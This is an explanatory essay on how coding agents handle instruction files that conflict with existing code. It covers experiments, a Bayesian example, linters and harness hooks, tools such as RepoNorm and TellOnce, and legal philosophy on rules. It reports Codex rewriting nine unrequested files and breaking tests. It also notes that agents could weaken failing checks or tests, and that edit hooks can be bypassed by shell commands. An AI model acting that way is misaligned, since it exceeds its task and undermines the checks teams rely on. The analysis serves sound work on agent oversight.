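Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. Xu and Wu don't explain these exceptions. For money, Claude Code may have matched the existing code because a mismatch would have made the new code incompatible with the modules around it, whereas a stray print statement breaks nothing. But Mohammadi and colleagues' agents wrote floating-point amounts next to code that used cents, so the risk of incompatibility doesn't always prevent a mismatch.

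Claude Code failed even when it noticed the conflict. In the 79 runs where it reported the conflict, it followed the file for 86.2% of its choices. In one reply, it concluded that the code was at fault, listing the existing modules that used logging and saying they "go against CLAUDE.md".

Its tests also passed every time, so a team that relied on them would have merged the code with the wrong conventions. The warning was in the final reply, which might go unread when the agent works unattended.

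Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs, a quarter of its total, it tried to remove the conflict by rewriting existing modules to match AGENTS.md. It deleted a median of 198 lines from nine existing files in those runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one project, a task board, Codex replaced a fixed set of named column values with plain text because AGENTS.md specified it, and the original tests could no longer import the old definition.

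A test can fail here even if the program still works, because some tests depend on the form of the code that the agent replaced. A team that wanted the change would have updated those tests too. But the request was only for a new feature, and a developer who expected one new function would have received changes to nine other files.

The extra sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. It helps even when nobody knows which line is stale. Some of the improvement in reporting is expected, since the sentence asks for a report. Xu and Wu didn't test that part of the sentence separately, but it probably did little to change Claude Code's choices, because Claude Code was already reporting nearly every conflict and still following the file.

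### Does it matter how the text arrives?

Mohammadi and colleagues left open why agents follow a written rule over the code when the two disagree. It could be because the rule has more authority, because it is in prose, or because the agent reads it first. Xu and Wu argue that the rule has more authority because the instruction file arrives in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output, which the instruction hierarchy ranks lower.

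This implies that agents should follow a stale file even after noticing that the code differs, and that an instruction to prefer the code should reverse the result. Both predictions held. Claude Code puts an emphatic introduction before the file, but Codex also followed the file without one, so that wording can't be the main cause.

Other explanations make the same predictions. For example, agents may follow an explicit rule over an example because a rule leaves less room for interpretation. They would then follow "Use print() for messages" even when existing modules use logging. They would also follow the extra sentence, because it is an explicit rule too. The experiment changed what the instructions said but always delivered the file and the code in the same way, so it can't show how much the delivery matters.

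Two results from other experiments suggest that the delivery channel doesn't fully explain what an agent follows. In Mohammadi and colleagues' workspace, the standard was an ordinary file that the agent had to open, so the rules and the code both arrived as tool output, yet the agent still followed the rules. This isn't a clean counterexample, because the tasks told the agent to reread STYLE.md, which may have given the file some of the user's authority. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 ignored a code example in the request in all 15 runs about text IDs. The example arrived in a user message and the conflicting code arrived as tool output, so a model that ranked sources by channel alone should have followed the example.

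A better test would keep the wording fixed and change how it reaches the agent. The line about print could appear in CLAUDE.md for one group of agents and in a README for another, with no instruction to read the README. A third group could receive an existing module pasted into the request. If the method of delivery decides the outcome, the line should have much less influence in the README than in CLAUDE.md, and the module should have somewhat more influence when pasted than when left in the repository.

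Claude Code's behavior can also be read more charitably, because nothing in these projects, as Xu and Wu describe them, showed whether the file or the code was newer. Xu and Wu called the file stale, but the same 40 projects could equally represent teams that had just agreed on new conventions and had not yet converted any code. In that case, the agents made the right choice 90.1% of the time, and the extra sentence made their work worse. The experiment shows which source agents follow, but doesn't test whether they can identify the outdated one.

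### The same disagreement during a migration

Suppose the refund team has moved its service to a hosting platform that collects whatever a program prints. The team decided to replace logging with print(), and last Thursday someone added "Use print() for messages" to the instruction file. Nobody has converted the modules yet. The file and the code are now identical to those in the stale project, but here the developer wants print() instead of logging.

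Bayes' rule gives a way to work out both cases. The agent starts with some odds that the developer wants logging rather than print. It then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how probable the evidence would be if the developer wanted logging, divided by how probable it would be if the developer wanted print:

odds after = odds before × P(line | logging) / P(line | print) × P(code | logging) / P(code | print)

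The numbers below are invented, and the odds before looking at the evidence are even.

| Probability of the evidence | Stale line | Fresh migration |
|---|---|---|
| The file has the print line, if the developer wants logging | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The file has the print line, if the developer wants print | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Every module uses logging, if the developer wants logging | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Every module uses logging, if the developer wants print | 0.05 | 0.8 |

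In the stale project, the line is two years old and the team moved the modules to logging a year ago. Old lines often survive a change like that, so the line could easily be there even if the developer wants logging (0.2). But if the team had wanted print all along, it would be very odd for every module to use logging (0.05). The result is:

0.2/0.9 × 0.9/0.05 = 4

The odds are 4 to 1 that the developer wants logging, or 80%, so the agent should follow the code.

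In the migration, the line is a few days old. People rarely add a line asking for something they don't want, and it has had no time to go stale (0.02). The old code is also just what one would expect, since nobody has had time to convert it (0.8). This gives:

0.02/0.9 × 0.9/0.8 = 1/40

Now the odds are 40 to 1 that the developer wants print, and the agent should follow the file.

The most important number is the last one in the table, the chance that the code would still look this way if the developer wanted print. Changing only this number in the stale column, from 0.05 to 0.8, turns odds of 4 to 1 for logging into 4 to 1 for print. The odds are even at 0.2. In practice, this number depends mainly on how much time and effort people have had available to make the code match the file.

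Multiplying the ratios assumes that the file and the code are independent given the developer's preference. The calculation counts all the modules as one piece of evidence because one person may have converted them all in an afternoon.

An agent that knows nothing about dates has to go by how common each case is. If the two cases above were the only ones and both mistakes were equally bad, the agent would do better to follow the code only if more than about 61% of disagreements came from stale lines. Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that the share is well below that for dependency rules but may be above it for descriptions of everyday practice.

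Xu and Wu advise makers of agent software to put "the code wins" in the system prompt. This would help teams with stale instruction files but hinder teams in the middle of a migration, because their agents would keep adding code in the old style. The rule also requires the agent to report the disagreement, so the developer would at least have a chance to notice. Developers who put the rule in their own user-level file can add an exception when a migration begins, but users may not know that a system prompt contains it.

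### What the dates can settle

Git can usually supply the missing dates. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, and `git log` shows when the modules changed, along with the commit messages. If the print line is older than the commits that introduced logging, it is probably stale. If it is newer than all of the code it contradicts, it is more likely to state an aim.

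The agent has to check when the line itself last changed, not just when the file did, because someone could have fixed a typo in the testing section yesterday without reading the line about print. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) found that the typical instruction file in its sample had last been updated 48 days earlier, but that files left untouched through more commits didn't contain more references to missing paths. A file's age therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether its contents are still correct. A line's date can also mislead, since a commit that only reformats the file makes every line look new.

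Later changes to the code can also help show whether a team meant its rule. The drop in Material UI imports from 132 to 74 is good evidence that the team did. Another project in Ghimire and Damian's sample banned Go's standard JSON package from its business code, which had 107 imports of the package when someone wrote the rule and 107 when the study ended. The team may not have started the migration, may have abandoned it, or may have meant the rule only for new code. The counts alone don't show which, so an agent that can reach the developer should ask.

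Agents can also make this evidence misleading. If they spend six months following an outdated instruction to use `print`, the newest modules will use `print` and the older ones `logging`, and the history will look like a migration to `print`. A commit that converts existing modules, or a commit message that gives a reason, is much better evidence of a decision than a series of new files in which agents followed the instruction file.

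Whether the dates support following the instruction file or the existing code, they apply only to the new code. A recent line about print in the instruction file is a good reason to use print in the refund endpoint, but the developer hasn't asked the agent to convert the rest of the project.

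## Turning conventions into checks and keeping files current

The refund project's line about print() stayed wrong for a year because nothing happened when the code contradicted it. If the team had instead set its linter to reject any import of the logging module, the first developer to convert a file from print() to logging would have got an error and had to change the setting before going on. When a check runs on every change, developers soon notice if it no longer matches the code.

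Checks can still go out of date in other ways. If the team sets the linter to check only the `payments` folder and later renames that folder `billing`, the linter will find no files to check and report no problems.

### Whole cents in seven forms

A model may not always follow a convention that is only a line in an instruction file. A program can apply the convention even when the model doesn't, but it checks only the part that someone has managed to express in code. For example, a check could miss much of the refund project's rule that money is a whole number of cents.

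| Form | How it could carry the rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | "Store money as whole cents" | Any mistake the agent thinks to avoid | Any mistake the agent overlooks |
| Formatter | It can't, because it only changes layout | Nothing | Everything |
| Linter | Rejects decimal numbers and division in payment code | `amount = 12.5` | `amount = 12`, meaning dollars |
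| Type checker | Requires every amount to be an integer | `refund(charge.amount / 2)`, because division gives a float in Python | `refund(12)`, and outside data of unknown type |
| Test | Refunds a $12.50 charge and checks that the provider receives 1250 | Dollars sent in place of cents | Anything the test doesn't run, such as partial refunds |
| Commit hook | Runs these checks before Git records a commit | The same mistakes, even if the agent forgot to check | The same gaps, and commits that skip the hook |
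| Harness hook | Runs these checks while the agent works | The same mistakes, while the agent can still fix them | The same gaps, and edits made in ways the hook doesn't cover |

The linter also raises false alarms. A tax rate of 0.2 is a legitimate decimal in payment code, so the team would have to list exceptions or limit the rule to certain variable names.

The hardest mistake to catch is `refund(12)`, because 12 is a valid integer. The team could define a separate `Cents` type and have the type checker reject plain integers. The agent would then have to write `Cents(12)`, which might make it consider the unit, but the type checker would accept that call even if the amount was wrong.

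A test can catch the wrong unit, but one that only compares values will accept a floating-point amount, because Python treats 1250 and 1250.0 as equal. If the agent writes the test and believes that amounts are in dollars, it will probably write a test that expects dollars, and its code will pass. A check that the team wrote earlier, such as one inside the shared function that calls the payment provider, doesn't have this problem.

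A formatter is well suited to enforcing a convention about quotation marks, though it can't enforce one about cents. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes a setup in which Claude Code runs the formatter Prettier after every edit to a file. If the agent writes single quotes, Prettier changes them to double quotes, and nothing appears in the conversation. The agent doesn't need to know the convention, so the team can delete the line about quotes from the instruction file.

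### When the check runs

Both kinds of hook only determine when existing checks run and what happens after a failure. A commit hook stops Git from recording the commit if a check fails, but anyone can skip the hook with `--no-verify`, and Git doesn't copy hooks along with the project. Teams therefore usually repeat the checks on a server before they merge a change.

A harness hook acts earlier. *YUL* (2026) defines hooks as commands that users set the harness to run at fixed points in the agent's loop. In Claude Code, one type runs after the model requests an action but before the harness carries it out, and another runs right after the action succeeds. If the first type blocks an edit, the model receives the hook's message in place of the usual result. For the refund project, the message could be "Amounts must be whole cents. Use 1250, not 12.5." The agent can then correct the edit and retry.

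A hook may block only some of the ways an agent can change a file. Anthropic's example hook for protecting sensitive files covers only Claude Code's two editing tools, so the agent can still change those files with a shell command. Anthropic suggests adding permission rules for some of those commands and using a sandbox to limit which files commands can write to.

Checking too early can also hinder the agent, because half-finished code often breaks rules that the finished version will satisfy. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which agents write mathematical proofs about software. The system runs the linter for the project's conventions only after the agent's turn, so that the model can first focus on finding a proof that works. For the refund project, it would make sense to block commits that contain a floating-point amount but allow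 intermediate edits that do.

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared enforced rules with written ones. One system had a limit of 30 steps built into the program, while a Claude Code workflow had its rules only in the prompt. The Claude Code agents frequently exceeded the limit when writing code, once reaching 67 steps. The other system never did, as expected, since the program enforced the limit. The Claude Code result is more useful, but it may not carry over to a rule about cents, because counting its own steps may be unusually hard for a model.

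### Why "run the linter" leaves no trace

Suppose the refund project's instruction file has two more lines, "Run the linter before you finish" and "No floating-point amounts". Anyone can check the second a week later by searching the finished files. For the first, an error that the linter would have reported is evidence that the agent skipped the linter or ignored its result. But clean files don't show that the agent ran it, because code that was clean from the start looks the same as code corrected after a linter run. This is why Voria and colleagues, who worked from finished commits, could check so few of the rules about commands.

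The harness does have the evidence, because every command passes through it. A hook could run when the agent tries to finish and send it back to work if it hasn't run the linter since its last edit. It would be simpler for the hook to run the linter itself. The team usually just wants clean code, so it can replace "run the linter" with "the linter must pass", which a server can check at any time.

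Some rules about how to work can't be turned into checks on the finished files. If the rule is "Ask before adding a dependency", the files show the new dependency but not whether the agent asked. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can check a proposed action, a finished file or a draft reply, depending on the rule. If the system doesn't have enough evidence, it records the result as unknown, not as compliance.

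Other conventions need judgment. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, recommends tests and linters for what a program can check, and written rules for the rest. At OpenAI, a second agent applies the written rules when it reviews a change. One rule protects a family of internal events that another product relies on, because renaming them to tidy the code would compile but break that product. A test could protect one event name, but the written rule also covers events added later.

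In OpenAI's main test, the reviewing agent found 98% of the problems it was supposed to find when it had such rules, and 58.3% without them. These are the company's figures for its own product. The post omits the number of cases and how often the agent objected to harmless changes, though Srikanth warns that broad rules produced noise.

### RepoNorm

Writing a check for a convention requires stating the convention first. RepoNorm (He et al., October 2026) tries to state a project's conventions automatically, before any coding task begins. Language models read the project and make the judgments, while an ordinary program runs the searches and applies fixed rules for accepting the results.

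1. **Written sources.** The program scans the project for instruction files, documentation, settings and automated workflows, and an agent suggests further places to look. A model then extracts possible norms, each with the files it governs, its condition and any exception.
2. **Checking the wording.** The program confirms that the quoted text or setting exists. A separate model judges whether the quotation supports the whole norm. A command that appears in one workflow, for instance, isn't enough for a project-wide requirement.
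3. **Unwritten conventions.** A model proposes a pattern from a few pieces of code, and the program lists all the code that the pattern ought to cover. RepoNorm inspects all of it or a sample, and marks each piece as supporting the pattern, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. It can narrow the pattern once, as it did for Jinja's list functions.
4. **The decision.** Norms from both routes go through a final comparison with the current project, and with Git history if a particular question calls for it. RepoNorm accepts a norm, rejects it or leaves it for review. It rejects one only if something in the current project contradicts it, and an unresolved condition means review.
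5. **Delivery.** RepoNorm writes the accepted norms as text pages, arranged by the folders and files they govern, with the evidence attached.

The result is still prose. The coding agent has to open the right page, decide which norms apply and follow them.

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 requests for new features in six fairly small Python projects. They compiled 160 norms relevant to these tasks, with the help of language models, and wrote automatic checks for them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted every task once with no extra guidance, once with documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki, and once with RepoNorm's pages. The score gives each task equal weight:

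compliance = average over tasks of [norms passed / (norms passed + norms failed)]

"Contribution" norms concern tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations. "Behavioural" norms concern what the software does, including compatibility and dependencies.

| Norms and model | No guidance | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, DeepSeek | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| Contribution, Qwen | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
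| Contribution, Gemini | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Behavioural, DeepSeek | 96.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Behavioural, Qwen | 94.8% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Behavioural, Gemini | 87.6% | 87.8% | 90.3% |

RepoNorm raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points, while CodeWiki hardly changed it. Neither clearly changed compliance with behavioural norms, which the agents mostly satisfied anyway. RepoNorm raised compliance by 6 to 9 points on norms that the task description didn't fully state.

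Many contribution norms, such as Jinja's changelog rule, are already in the project's contribution guide. An agent told to read that guide might have achieved much of the same gain at far lower cost, but He and colleagues didn't compare RepoNorm with this approach or with an instruction file written by the project's developers. They also didn't test RepoNorm's parts separately, so the results don't show whether its most elaborate part, the search for unwritten conventions, helped.

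The agents solved 6 to 9 percentage points more tasks with RepoNorm than with no guidance, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Very few solutions both worked and satisfied every norm. DeepSeek produced ten such solutions in 121 tasks with RepoNorm and four without it.

RepoNorm gets some norms wrong and misses others. In a sample of 300 accepted norms, 86% were correct in every detail, according to GPT-6 Astra, whose verdicts mostly matched those of two human reviewers. Each of the projects' 14 versions had about 142 accepted norms, so around 20 per version probably contained a mistake. RepoNorm fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly covered another 28.

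When an automatic reviewer accepted more of the doubtful candidates, full coverage rose from 22% to 53%, but the share of correct norms fell to 75%. By the same arithmetic, each version would have more than 100 flawed norms. He and colleagues didn't give this larger collection to the coding agents, so it isn't known whether the extra coverage would be worth the extra mistakes.

Preparing the norms took about nine minutes per version. With them, the agents used about a third more text and about a quarter more time on the tasks than without guidance. The pages also go out of date as the project changes, so a team that adopted RepoNorm would have another set of documents to keep current. He and colleagues acknowledge that updating them isn't yet efficient.

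### Learning rules from corrections

Teams can also collect rules from developers' corrections. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft that turned accepted review comments into standing rules. Whoever received a comment added a rule to the shared instruction file if they thought the same mistake could plausibly happen again elsewhere, and every later session loaded it. The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks.

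Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and report that none recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the team had added a rule against it. This is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because there were only 11 sessions, and every session after a rule was added counts as an exposure, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing new code. The study also had no comparison without the rules, so it shows that the method is practical but not how many mistakes it prevents.

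An early rule required agents to dispose of every resource of a certain kind after use. This was too broad, because one kind of network client belonged to the framework and the agent's code was not supposed to dispose of it. A later rule prohibited disposing of that client, and the two rules contradicted each other until a reviewer noticed and the team narrowed the first. Aggarwal and Ghalaty write that the team rarely removes rules, so such contradictions may become more common as the file grows.

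TellOnce does something similar for one user's corrections. If the user says "Keep the workaround in this project", a model works out what should persist and where it applies. Instructions for the current task don't become lasting rules, and unclear corrections stay inactive. Where possible, TellOnce also prepares a check. It makes up examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and has a separate model call label them without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce uses the check only if the labels match the intended answers and the check gives the expected result on every example.

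Zhou and colleagues first measured how much such checks could help, using 19 tasks based on one developer's past corrections. Averaged over six models, agents satisfied 31.6% of the developer's preferences with no rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% with the same preferences as structured rules that a checker applied as they worked. With the structured rules, agents satisfied about five more of the 29 preferences tested than with the text rules. The structured rules were also worded differently, so the gain may not come entirely from checking.

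In a larger experiment with simulated users, three models given the selected rules only as text broke at least one preference in 50% to 85% of cases on the ClawArena benchmark. With the full system, which includes checks and revisions, they did so in 35% to 69% of cases. On travel-planning tasks, where the text alone already worked well, the improvement was under three percentage points. Neither set of tasks was mainly about programming. On real coding tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured solution quality, not compliance with preferences, and found gains of less than two points in the agent's first delivered version.

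### When agents write their own instructions

Agents now make some of the changes to instruction files. Of GitHub's 100 most-starred projects, 52 had such a file, and Sharma found that 393 of the 2,573 commits to these files (15.3%) were AI-written. He counted a commit as AI-written only if an agent's account had made it or its message named an AI co-author. One project, garrytan/gstack, accounted for 101 of the 393. Without that project, the AI-written share was 6% in the final quarter of 2025, 8–12% in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and 22% from 1 October to 27 November 2026.

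These figures are a lower bound, because many developers don't declare an agent's help. Some of the rise could come from developers switching tools, since Claude Code adds a co-author line by default and some others don't. An AI-written commit may contain exactly what a developer asked for, so the figures don't show how many of the rules were the agent's idea.

Agents' notes can be useful. In the comparison of workflows for scientific software, Claude Code's notes from its first run helped a later run skip an irrelevant folder and avoid a known mistake in translating code. But a note can also turn a guess into a rule. In the refund project, this could happen as follows:

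1. The agent needs a name for the field that holds the customer's reason for a refund. Nothing in the project points either way, so it picks `reason_text`.
2. The developer asks it to update AGENTS.md with anything the next session should know. It adds "Free-text fields end in `_text`".
3. Later agents load this line and follow it.
4. Two months later a dozen fields end in `_text`, and the file and the code agree.

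A tool such as RepoNorm would probably accept this as a genuine norm because it would find a written rule, plenty of supporting code and no counterexamples, even though all of that evidence comes from one guess. If the team then added a linter rule, people would have to follow the guess too.

Human review works best at the second step, when the rule is one line in a proposed change and no other code depends on it. The reviewer can ask who decided on the rule, and delete the line if nobody did. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's format makes that easier because each rule has a record of the comment or event that led to it. But even in their project, 4 of the first 18 rules were "self-discovered", meaning they came from the agent's own analysis, not a reviewer's correction. TellOnce is stricter and requires any change to a rule to be based on the user's own words.

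Reviewers are more likely to catch a false claim about how the software works than a harmless-looking preference about names. They can look up the claim, as the Microsoft team did with its network client, but they have little reason to object to the preference and may approve it even if nobody wanted it. They also can't catch rules they never see, such as those in the private notes that Claude Code keeps on one developer's machine. They may also have less time for each change. Srikanth reports that the weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026.

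Turning a convention into a check doesn't stop an agent from changing it either. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which Codex wrote all the code, including the tests and the configuration of the automatic checks. An agent with that much access could satisfy a failing check by weakening it. A team can require a person to approve any change to the checks, the hooks or the instruction file, even if it lets agents merge other work on their own.

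Some teams remove their instruction files, as the maintainers of the Codex repository (openai/codex) did with its root AGENTS.md at the end of September 2026. Two months earlier, Srikanth had used the review rules in that repository's AGENTS.md as his main example. Sharma gives no reason for the deletion. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* offers general advice to revisit AGENTS.md files to avoid bloated context, but it does not explain this deletion. The maintainers may have decided that the file was no longer useful, or they may have moved the guidance elsewhere.

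## Does writing intent down only move the gap?

A team that deletes its instruction file also deletes anything in it that agents couldn't learn from the code. A sceptic could reply that the team loses little, because the file never closed the specification gap in the first place. The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. An agent has to interpret a written rule before it can apply it.
2. People write rules before they have seen the cases that the rules will govern.
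3. People can't write down a preference that they haven't noticed they have.
4. The text ages, because the code and the team's wishes change while the words stay the same.

The sceptic concludes that a developer who writes down what they want only moves the gap from what the request leaves open to what the instruction file leaves open.

### Every rule needs a reader

Legal philosophers have argued about the first premise for decades. H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) discusses it in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, which begins with two fathers teaching their sons how to behave in church. One takes off his hat and tells his son to do as he does. The other states the rule that every man and boy must take off his hat. The son who has only the example can't tell whether it matters which hand his father used to remove the hat or where he put it, doubts that the rule seems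 to remove.

An agent that copies the charge endpoint is like the son learning from an example, and an instruction file is an attempt to give it the rule. Hart agrees that rules are clearer than examples, but only up to a point. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars. It's less clear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates, so somebody has to decide whether they are enough like cars in the ways that matter. Hart calls this open texture, and in such cases the rule gives little more guidance than an example would.

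The instruction "Do not add dependencies" also leaves some cases unclear. It clearly covers a new payment library, but it may or may not cover a tool that only the tests use, or a newer version of a library the project already has. An agent could also copy 300 lines from a library into the project. That would add nothing to the list of dependencies, but the team would have to maintain code it didn't write.

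Language models disagree about what rules require. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested five open-weight models on 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. The models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. But these rules were vaguer than most lines in an instruction file. One of the rules that caused the most disagreement required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models would surely disagree less about an instruction to run `make test`.

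Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. In their 1958 debate, which Schauer (2008) reviews in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller argued that a rule's language can never settle a case by itself. His counterexample was a working army truck that some residents want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but nobody made the rule to keep out memorials.

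The software engineer Addy Osmani gives a similar example in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (2026). An instruction file tells the agent to run the test suite before every commit, and the agent runs all of it after changing only the documentation. The rule's wording clearly applies, but the tests check nothing that the agent changed. An agent has to know the rule's purpose to see this, and few lines in these files explain their purpose.

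### Rules come before their cases

Hart gives two reasons why nobody can write a rule detailed enough to settle every case. People don't know all the situations that will come up, and they haven't decided what they would want in them. Whoever made the park rule wanted quiet, but they didn't have to weigh quiet against children's play until a child arrived with an electric toy car. They had no intention about toy cars when they wrote the rule, so even a careful reader can't recover one.

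The refund team could end up in the same position. "Store money as whole cents" works while every customer pays in dollars. If the company starts selling in Japan, where the yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, the team could store ¥500 as 500, or as 50,000 so that every currency has two implied decimal places. It has never had a preference between these. If the line's author had covered foreign currencies, they would have been settling the question "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart puts it.

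Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes the other for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons people hardly ever write one: they can't think of every circumstance, thinking and drafting take time, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Even a contract that looks complete may not be. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't mean to promise delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

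Some gaps are deliberate. If the parties to a contract expect to know more later, they may prefer to leave a question open and renegotiate. A developer who starts with a five-line instruction file and adds to it as problems arise does much the same.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, the numerical goals that designers set for AI systems in training, but their reasons apply equally to instruction files. A gap in an instruction file is probably less dangerous than one in a contract, because a supplier can profit from a gap and a coding agent usually has no competing interest. But an agent whose training rewarded it for passing tests, for example, might weaken a test if nothing in the file forbids it.

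### What the writer doesn't notice

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argues that programmers know more than they can put in any document. He calls their understanding of a program a "theory" and treats it, rather than the code, as the main product of their work. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world outside it, justify each of its parts, and see when a new demand resembles something the program already does.

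Naur's main case is about a compiler. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major proposals, group B added patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure instead of using facilities it already had. Group A spotted these problems immediately and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

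This story doesn't quite support the premise about unnoticed preferences. Group A had noticed the compiler's facilities and discussed them at length in the documentation. Group B failed to see where they applied, which is a problem of interpretation.

Another of Naur's cases fits the premise better. A group of programmers had spent years installing and repairing a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. They worked from memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The people who ran the system at individual sites had the documentation but kept running into problems that the programmers could easily solve. The programmers evidently knew things that weren't in the documents, and couldn't say what was missing.

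These cases show that particular documents failed. Naur's stronger claim, that no document could succeed, depends on a philosophical argument. Having the theory of a program means recognising similarities between situations, and he thinks people can't reduce those similarities to criteria, just as they can't for the likeness between two faces or two tunes.

If he is right, rules can't convey the theory, but examples might convey some of it. Language models learn many similarities from examples without anyone stating the criteria. An agent could therefore learn things from existing code that its programmers would struggle to put into words, but it could also learn choices they made by accident.

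Osmani makes a more everyday version of Naur's point. Developers may never write down what an agent needs because they have known it for so long that it no longer occurs to them. He cites work by Arize AI in which a program wrote the instructions. It ran an agent on training tasks, had a language model explain the failures, revised the instructions and repeated. Osmani reports that accuracy rose by 5.19% on projects outside the training set, and by 10.87% on later issues from a project that was in it. This suggests that people don't think to write some useful instructions. But the program learned from failed tasks, and an agent can complete a task while breaking many of a developer's preferences.

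Few people would dispute the fourth premise, and the stale files that Xu and Wu found in Supabase and Codex bear it out.

### Rules about rules

A developer who finds that agents misread a rule can add another rule about how to read it. Hart doubts that this could remove all uncertainty, because rules of interpretation are also general rules in ordinary language and can't "provide for their own interpretation". Naur takes a related point from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person can follow a rule intelligently or stupidly, so if intelligence were only a matter of following rules, they would need more rules for following the first ones intelligently, and so on without end.

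Xu and Wu's sentence telling agents to follow the existing code over the documentation is a rule about which source wins. It needs interpretation too:

- Is a comment inside a module part of the documentation or part of the code?
- If nine modules use print and three use logging, which is the existing convention?
- If someone added a rule last week that the old code doesn't follow yet, does the documentation disagree with the code, or is it a plan for changing it?

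The developer could write another rule to answer each question, and each answer would raise questions of its own.

The sentence still worked well in practice. Xu and Wu's projects were what Hart calls plain cases, because all the existing code used one convention and the instruction file required another. Competent readers agree about plain cases without another rule, so the regress stops there. The regress would be more of a problem in the project where nine modules use print and three use logging, a case Xu and Wu didn't test.

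He, Nadeem and colleagues came close to testing Hart's claim directly. They took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and gave the models one of 12 reading strategies, based on the principles that courts use. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, and another was to read it broadly. They measured disagreement by its entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judgments that reached verdict *y*. D is zero when all the models agree and highest when they split evenly. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no reading strategy. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. The strategies are themselves rules about how to read rules, and none made the models agree completely.

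### Does the conclusion follow?

The four premises show that a gap remains after intent is written down. To conclude that writing *only moves* the gap, the sceptic must also show that the new gap is as large as the old one, and none of the premises supports that.

Hart, whose work best supports the first two premises, rejected a similar conclusion about law. Some sceptics noticed that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule, and decided that courts have no real rules, only decisions. Hart thought they were disappointed because they had expected rules to be perfect. He wrote that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." For example, if you promise to visit a friend, you can break that promise when you need to look after someone who is dangerously ill, but you still can't stay at home for any reason you like.

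Some replies also apply specifically to instruction files. One is that a single line serves many sessions. Without it, a developer and their colleagues have to remember to explain the rule about cents in every request. This reply accepts all four premises but limits the conclusion. Even if the gap were as large as before, the team would deal with it once rather than in every request. But Xu and Wu note that a stale line causes the same error in every task, for every agent and every team member, until someone corrects it.

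Another reply is that people can inspect and correct a written gap. If a request doesn't mention dependencies, the omission leaves no trace, and the developer can't open a model and edit its habits. But they can read a line in AGENTS.md, argue about it and change it. When the question about yen comes up, the team can decide what it wants and add the answer. Nobody can foresee every case or notice every preference in advance, but on this view they don't have to. Writing intent down helps less with stale lines, because people rarely go back to check them. People also can't inspect a line that isn't there, so the team may not realise it cares about dependencies until an agent adds one.

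He, Nadeem and colleagues automated part of this correction. One model judged cases using each of the 12 reading strategies, and the system rewrote the rule to make the verdicts agree more often. They report that this significantly improved consistency. But all 12 readings could agree on a meaning the rule's author didn't intend, so a developer using such a system would still have to check the new wording.

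A team can also turn some rules into checks, and this reply does deny a premise. Once a rule is a linter setting, the agent doesn't need to interpret it, because the linter always gives the same result for the same code. Whoever wrote the check had to interpret the rule, but only once, and their colleagues can see the result. The denial holds only for what the check covers. Hart also points out that when people fix a rule's meaning by a few features of the plain case, they make it predictable but decide future cases blindly, as with the linter that rejects all decimals in payment code, including tax rates.

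Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a further reply by comparing a robot with a human worker. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its way. A person paid per box will walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows that other people would hold her responsible for breaking it. The gap in her contract does no harm because she can fill it from what she knows about other people's expectations.

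A coding agent has learned many of programmers' common expectations in training, so for those it is more like the person than the robot. It doesn't need a line telling it not to delete the database. This reply also limits the conclusion without disputing the premises. How much a file leaves open matters less than how often the agent gets those things wrong.

### A formula for one line

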